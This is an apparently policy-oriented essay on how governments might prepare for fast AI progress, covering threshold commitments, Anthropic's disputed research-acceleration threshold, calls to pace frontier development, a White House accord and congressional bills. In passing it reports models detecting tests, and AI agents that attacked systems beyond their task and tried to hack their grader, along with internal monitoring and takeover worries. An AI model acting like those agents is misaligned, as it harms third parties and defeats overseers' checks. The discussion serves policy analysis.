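In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with every region represented. The panel's first report restates Bengio and colleagues' evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and the report cites the earlier work, so it is not independent confirmation.

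More usefully, the panel explains why the evidence is late. Developers know much more about their models than governments do, and they design most of the safety tests. Models can memorise published tests, and some can detect when they are being tested. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and describes ways to get evidence sooner, including independent testing, incident reporting and monitoring models after release. All of these would shorten the first two stages.

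The panel also found that governments and companies use more than 40 types of governance measure, such as laws, standards and codes of ethics, but rarely check whether they work. It suggests, in a discussion of AI's use in elections, that many governance systems are still better at responding to harm than at preventing it. The panel therefore gives reasons to worry about waiting, but little evidence that any particular early measure would succeed.

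Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and the report does not tell governments to act before they are certain. UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That is a political judgement, although a reasonable reader of the report could share it.

### The case for waiting

Early rules can be wrong and may stay in force for a long time. In 1865 the British Parliament required a person to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited these vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the speed limits still applied when light motor cars arrived and lasted until 1896. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that favours faster and more adaptable regulation, warns that the AI Act may likewise be premature and commit institutions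 to rules that do not suit how AI develops.

Early action can also injure people directly. In early 1976, an outbreak of swine flu at a US army base made officials fear a pandemic like that of 1918. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone, and about 45 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped in December. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused around 450 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, or roughly one for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

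An organised response can include a planned delay. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. Officials had to decide on production early because it took months, but they could have waited to decide on vaccination until the virus spread beyond the base.

Waiting can also bring better information. In cryptography, the eight years of testing exposed Rainbow's weakness. Waiting only helps in this way if someone collects evidence during the delay and will have time to act on it.

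### When acting early is cheaper

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose early action costs 1 unit and completely prevents the damage from fast change, which has probability p. If a government waits and change is fast, it suffers a loss of 10 and still has to pay the cost of 1. If it waits and change is slow, it pays nothing. The expected costs are:

acting early: 1

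waiting: p × (10 + 1) = 11p

Acting early is cheaper when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%, so it can be the cheaper choice even if the government thinks fast change is unlikely. For example, economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average probability of 14%. That would be high enough to make acting early cheaper if these costs were right and rapid progress caused the loss.

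Now suppose early action also does harm h, whether change is fast or slow, and prevents only a share e of the loss. Acting early then costs 1 + h + 10p(1 − e), and it is cheaper than waiting when:

p > (1 + h) / (1 + 10e)

| Harm done by early action | Probability needed if it prevents the whole loss | Probability needed if it prevents half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 36% | 67% |
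| 5 | 55% | Never cheaper |

With a harm of only 1, the economists' 14% is no longer enough to justify the measure, even if it works perfectly. People who agree about the speed of AI can still disagree about whether to act if they have different views of how well early rules work. The UN panel found that hardly anyone measures how well such rules work, and that gap matters as much here as the uncertainty in the forecasts.

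The first calculation also assumes that a government that waits learns nothing until the damage is done. Suppose instead that there is a probability q of a clear warning in time to prevent the loss, and that early action is harmless and fully effective. The average cost of waiting is then p × (11 − 10q). If q is 50%, acting early is cheaper only when p exceeds 17%. If q is 90%, p must exceed 50%. A government with a short response lag can use a later warning, so it can wait longer.

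The costs are invented, but the calculation shows how the cases differ. For cryptography that protects long-lived secrets, q is close to zero, because an attacker may already have copied the data when the warning comes. Adopting the new algorithms sooner than necessary also does little harm, so the case for acting early is strong even if an attack is unlikely. The decision is closer for detailed rules on AI in hiring, because bad rules could do real harm and an unfair system usually injures people gradually, which gives a regulator time to learn from the first cases. However, the applicants in those cases are harmed while the regulator waits.

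## Preparing before the speed is known

Early action is easiest to justify when it does little harm if change turns out to be slow. Some measures have this advantage because they take effect only when AI reaches a stated level. Others, such as better software security, would be useful anyway. Slowing AI development is more contested, because it could delay benefits and rivals might not slow down.

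### Promises tied to a measurement

A threshold commitment is a promise to take a stated action once a stated measurement reaches a certain level. Whoever makes it has to choose the measurement, the level and the action, and should name someone independent to verify them. People can settle these details while the level is still far off, so they don't have to negotiate them in a crisis. If AI improves slowly, nothing triggers the promise and very little is lost.

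A 1991 US banking law, for example, requires regulators to restrict a bank more tightly as its capital, which absorbs its losses, shrinks. Once the bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, they normally have 90 days to take it over. Banks report their figures every quarter, and examiners can inspect the books. Many banks still failed after 2008, at great cost to the deposit insurance fund. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the rules often took effect too late, because loans can go bad long before a bank's reported capital falls.

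A threshold for AI capability has the same problem, so the trigger has to be well below the level that would be dangerous. If capability doubles every T days, measuring it takes m days and the planned action takes a days, the trigger should be no higher than:

danger level / 2^((m + a)/T)

Suppose measuring takes 90 days and acting takes 180. If capability doubles every 131 days, the trigger should be at about a quarter of the danger level. If it doubles every 197 days, the trigger can be at about 39%. A trigger at half the danger level would be too late in both cases.

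### Anthropic's dispute over its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, does not seem close to this. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

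Whether progress counts as having doubled can depend on what is considered normal. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose a company's benchmark scores rose 8 points a year at first, 15 a year after it found a new training method, and 28 a year now. The current pace is 3.5 times the first rate but only 1.9 times the second, so it would not count as a doubling under the stricter comparison.

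In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and METR took several positions on whether the company had met the threshold. The table draws on Zinner, Brinsa and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of that report | Central estimate just below 2, but more than 2 is plausible |
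| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic may meet the threshold imminently |
| 5 November | METR's review | Models from mid-July had plausibly crossed it, though most researchers involved leaned against this |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, based on its overall progress and what it expects from future models |

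The last two positions are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But an outsider would have struggled to tell from these documents when the promise took effect. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after reading METR's findings that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the line.

METR's 95% interval for the acceleration in benchmark scores was 1.5 to 2.8, so the trigger, a doubling, fell within the range of uncertainty. A rule that required action unless the company could rule out a doubling would have taken effect, but one that required confidence in a doubling would not. Whoever writes a threshold should therefore say in advance whether to act in doubtful cases.

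The evidence also comes late. If the best score normally rises 14 points a year and the pace doubles, after three months the score will be only 3.5 points above the old trend, a gap that one unusually good or bad model could hide. Anthropic conceded in its November filings that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Counting expected progress is a sensible response, but it makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models.

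After meeting the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It also plans to do more security research and to test systematically whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. These steps would make fast research safer without slowing it down. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to them alone. Anthropic was still working out the implications when it announced that it had met the threshold.

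This commitment gave Anthropic a reason to measure its own progress, METR a claim to check and the public a date on which the company changed its assessment. But Anthropic chose the threshold, decided when it was met and can rewrite it. According to its own change log, the company has already split its threshold for AI research into two levels. Revisions can improve a rule, but nothing in a voluntary policy stops a company from weakening the rule when compliance becomes burdensome.

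### The call to slow down

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work and institutions can catch up. On 28 July 2026, staff at leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324.

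The letter asked for the ability to slow AI down if that became necessary, so people could support it without wanting a slowdown yet. OpenAI endorsed it as a company on roughly those terms. Meta was less united. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Mark Zuckerberg complained on the day of the letter that rival companies' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

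On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and called for companies to slow down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group might be able to take over much of the internet.

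Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers would have learned little from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people, cheat on tests and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

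Amodei's plan had three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for a slowdown and promised similar access, and that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind also supported a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

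Some critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei rejects both a ban and a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first and partly because he thinks companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can build it safely, and asks whether he would support a pause that included every country, which would remove the worry about authoritarian states.

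### How much time a slowdown could gain

If AI's 50% time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow from 40 hours to a working year in about two years. Developers would have to cut the pace of progress by about a third to delay that by one year, and by half to delay it by two. Either would be a much larger change than any company has made so far.

Anthropic has moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen its security and work on the model's alignment first. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of the 131-day doubling time. The delay could hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but it gives society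 little extra time if other companies carry on.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make this wait 60 to 90 days, with a regulator able to extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Research would continue with older models during the wait. At the 131-day rate, a model 14 days older has a time horizon about 7% shorter, and one 90 days older has one about 38% shorter.

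The longer wait would therefore weaken the feedback from AI to AI research without stopping it. It would also give people time to study a model before using it to help build the next one, and that time is currently short. METR found that Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October, so with a 90-day wait the company might finish a new model before it could use the previous one for AI research.

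### Preparing for pacing without adopting it

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes preparing for pacing but leaves open whether to do it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They think it is less clear how much this automation would accelerate capabilities or how dangerous it would be, and they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harms.

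If pacing became necessary, the first step would be to define the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power away from the most dangerous research, which it could instead use to make automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI. Unlike an equal slowdown everywhere, this would still let a hospital adopt current models as fast as it liked.

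To avoid damaging mistakes, Fist and colleagues set five conditions for any measure. It should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes a problem. It should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

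Their recommendations cover seven areas, from transparency and government expertise to diplomacy. They want companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, but would require disclosure only for matters such as risk management and incidents. They also recommend developing technology that would let countries that distrust each other check whether each is keeping an agreement.

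These preparations would also reduce the risk of a badly designed response later. Fist and colleagues worry that a political backlash against AI could produce blunt measures such as broad bans on new data centres. A government that already had good information and narrower tools could offer an alternative.

The weakness of this approach is that preparation can replace a decision. If nobody agrees beforehand what evidence would justify pacing, a government could have excellent data on AI research and still spend a year arguing about it. The proposal includes thresholds to address this, but Anthropic's experience shows that they would be hard to define.

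### Verification and international competition

Outsiders cannot currently confirm that a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The post accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had already disclosed one to investors in October, and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk.

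Evaluators inside the companies are the most promising answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. They could see which models researchers were using and whether a training run had started, which satellite images of a data centre don't show. But Zvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

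Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

If one country slows AI development alone, the time it gains before its competitors catch up cannot exceed its lead. Suppose the US is six months ahead of China and halves its pace while China continues at the original pace. China catches up after a year, and US developers have gained six months for safety work. If the US slows by a third instead, China takes 18 months to catch up, but US developers still gain only six months.

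Gaining a year or two would therefore require Chinese participation, a larger American lead, or a Chinese slowdown that follows the American one. Such a slowdown is possible if Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American advances. Zvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. Amodei wants to extend the lead through tighter chip controls and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such controls could make pacing safer for the US but also make China less willing to cooperate.

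The two governments have taken at least one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline can help both sides avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either side check how fast the other is developing AI.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each agreed to four layers of oversight:

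- controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies have until 31 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the January standards will largely determine how demanding the audits are.

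The accord took effect much faster than a law could have, and its short deadlines make failures easy to spot. But Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord also doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

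Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | What it would add | When the government could act |
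|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | When it judges a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Compulsory approval of advanced models | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | During development, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

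The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would explicitly let the government pace AI, but it also shows how hard that is to do by law. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, most of it would take effect about 18 months later, around the end of 2028. Over those 18 months, the time horizon would grow about 7-fold at METR's slower rate and 18-fold at the faster one. On the faster trend, it would by then reach benchmark tasks that take a person about a working year.

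The timing of the government's power also matters, because an approval rule that applied only at release would miss models that a company used internally to speed up its research. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, addressed part of this problem. Fist and colleagues explain that it would have required developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

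Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a strong law more likely, but such a law would still need Trump's signature. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the regulations.

### Resilience instead of restriction

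Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's economic effects to take decades, but they expect its dangers sooner. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they accept that an attacker can use a new capability without the slow process organisations go through to adopt it. They propose building resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover, whatever its source.

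Governments probably can't keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands for long. Nuclear non-proliferation depends on enriched uranium being hard to make, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To stop the spread of dangerous capabilities, a government might have to license models, restrict those that anyone can download and perhaps limit where researchers can travel. Even then, a single discovery that made models much cheaper to train could make these controls ineffective.

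Cybersecurity is their main precedent. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies and governments responded mostly with better browsers and operating systems, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws. For years, freely available tools have found software flaws far faster than people can, and they have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

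Kapoor and Narayanan want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. For biological weapons, they would focus on the steps that come after someone gets information from an AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders, governments can track dangerous materials, and experts can test whether the safeguards work. These measures would also help against an attacker who never used AI.

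The argument is strongest where defenders can repair systems quickly and survive the failures they miss. It is weaker for biological attacks, because a single success could kill a great many people before defenders could recover. The argument mainly concerns misuse, although good security would also help against AI systems that attack computers without human direction. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition will not be smooth and that restricting access may help in the short run.

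Delay and resilience can therefore work together. OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the details of the weaknesses they found in cryptography, which gives organisations time to install replacements. A few months of restricted access can be very valuable, but nearly all of that value depends on defenders using the time to repair systems.

Governments have underinvested in resilience because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to cooperate for years. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on AI companies are politically tempting because they put the burden on the companies that create the risk and a president can often impose them alone. These reasons are a fair explanation of past neglect, but they also count against their proposal, because a plan that relies on slow, cooperative work may fail when change is fast if the government is bad at that work.

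### Choices that cannot wait

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, written before that essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions in a period of very fast change would come early and be hard to reverse. This is a reason not to rely mainly on recovering from mistakes. A society can repair a damaged power grid, but it might never recover from letting one person or group use advanced AI to seize permanent control.

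"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the technological progress of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. People don't think any faster, so they get a tenth of the usual time to understand each development. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the negotiators would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

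MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these problems can be left to future AI advisers, which might solve them better than people can now. But others may arrive before trustworthy superintelligence does, and some solutions are available only beforehand. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will be ahead, but a country with a decisive lead would have much less reason to agree.

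They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, keeping access to the best AI open to many parties, and starting work early on areas with few rules, such as ownership of resources in space and the rights of digital minds. They also recommend building AI tools that help people reason and negotiate, and removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI.

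Deciding which choices are urgent is hard, because people who expect very fast change can find a reason to settle almost anything now. An early rule about digital minds, for instance, might lock in a mistake. The case for acting early is clearest when waiting would remove an option that acting would keep open. Keeping chip production in several countries meets that condition, but writing a detailed legal code for a technology nobody has built probably does not.

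The two positions also overlap more than their forecasts suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan dislike defences that rely on a single point of control, and MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a single group controlling advanced AI. Both pairs have reason to object to a licensing system that left only one or two companies able to develop the best models.

### Staff and data inside government

Governments need people who understand AI to carry out any of these plans well. State capacity, a government's ability to make and carry out decisions, here includes technical staff, secure computers for testing models, and the legal right to see company data. A government that hires technical staff only after an incident will lose months to recruitment and security checks.

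The US took some steps in an executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up classified tests of AI models and a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the government kept confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Some test details should stay secret so that companies cannot train models to pass them. But if the review rules are also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a review was demanding.

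Better data on companies and workers would also help governments decide when to act. Current figures on AI adoption are much more reliable for the number of users than for hours of use, and most evidence on automated research remains inside the companies. Collecting such data costs little compared with almost any other policy, but statisticians need several years of consistent figures before they can recognise an unusual change.

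### Help for displaced workers

Income support can work like a threshold commitment, starting automatically when unemployment reaches a set level. US unemployment insurance usually pays for up to 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits programme adds up to 13 more when unemployment in a state is high. Under the standard rule, the extra weeks start when at least 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits and that share is at least 20% higher than its average over the same period in the previous two years.

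This works well in an ordinary recession, when unemployment jumps, but it could fail if AI displaced people gradually. A claim rate that rose by 10% a year would double in just over seven years, but it would never be more than about 15% above the average of the previous two years. Some states have an additional trigger that doesn't use this comparison, and the others could adopt one.

Automatic benefits would also miss many of the people most likely to be affected. Young people who never get a first job usually don't qualify because they have no work history, and people who give up looking for work generally lose their benefits. A government could prepare by deciding now how it would support these groups and testing whether its payment system could handle a sudden rise in claims.

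Help for people who lose their jobs should not depend on proving that AI was the cause, since even economists with detailed payroll data cannot settle that question. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, which stopped accepting new petitions in 2022, helped workers only after officials found that foreign trade had contributed to their job losses. A similar rule for AI would delay payments and lead to disputes about causes. It would also be unfair, because someone who loses a job for another reason needs just as much help.

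### Which measures work at any speed

In the table, "slow" means that AI's effects spread over several decades, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. "Fast" means that AI takes over much office work within about ten years. "Very fast" means that AI automates its own research within a few years and technology then advances about ten times as fast as before.

| Measure | Slow change | Fast change | Very fast change |
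|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff and data in government | Improve ordinary policy | Shorten the response lag | Essential, but may still fall behind |
| Incident reports and outside evaluators | Find ordinary failures | Give earlier warning | Among the few ways to see what is happening |
| Better cybersecurity and DNA screening | Useful against existing threats | Very useful | Very useful, but not sufficient |
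| Automatic help for workers | Useful in recessions | Very useful | Useful at first, then may need far more money |
| Company threshold commitments | Cost little and may never apply | Useful if someone outside can enforce them | Likely to trigger too late |
| Technology to verify agreements | Probably never needed | Makes pacing possible | Has to exist beforehand |
| Slowing frontier development now | Delays benefits for little gain | Depends on rivals and on how companies use the time | Could help most, but is hardest to enforce |
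| Strict limits on access to AI | High cost, little benefit | Gain a few months | Gain a few months, which could matter a lot |
| Early agreements to prevent concentrated power | Modest benefit | Useful | May be impossible later |

The measures in the first four rows are worthwhile at all three speeds. Regardless of AI, hospitals need protection from hackers and workers lose jobs in recessions. Governments already use AI and regulate companies that sell it. Early agreements on power are also worthwhile if they keep options open without adding much bureaucracy.

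Technology for verifying agreements would help little if change were slow, but it is still a good investment. The research is cheap compared with what governments and companies spend on AI, and nobody can develop the technology quickly once negotiators need it. Threshold commitments also cost little to make. They need an outside verifier and an action the company would not have taken anyway if they are to be worth much under fast change.

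The case for slowing development now or restricting access to AI depends much more on the forecast. Someone who expects slow change can reasonably reject both measures, while someone who expects AI to automate its own research by 2028 can reasonably want a slowdown to start before anyone has perfected ways to check compliance. They could still agree to put evaluators inside AI companies, because the evaluators would help enforce a slowdown and provide evidence on whether one is needed.
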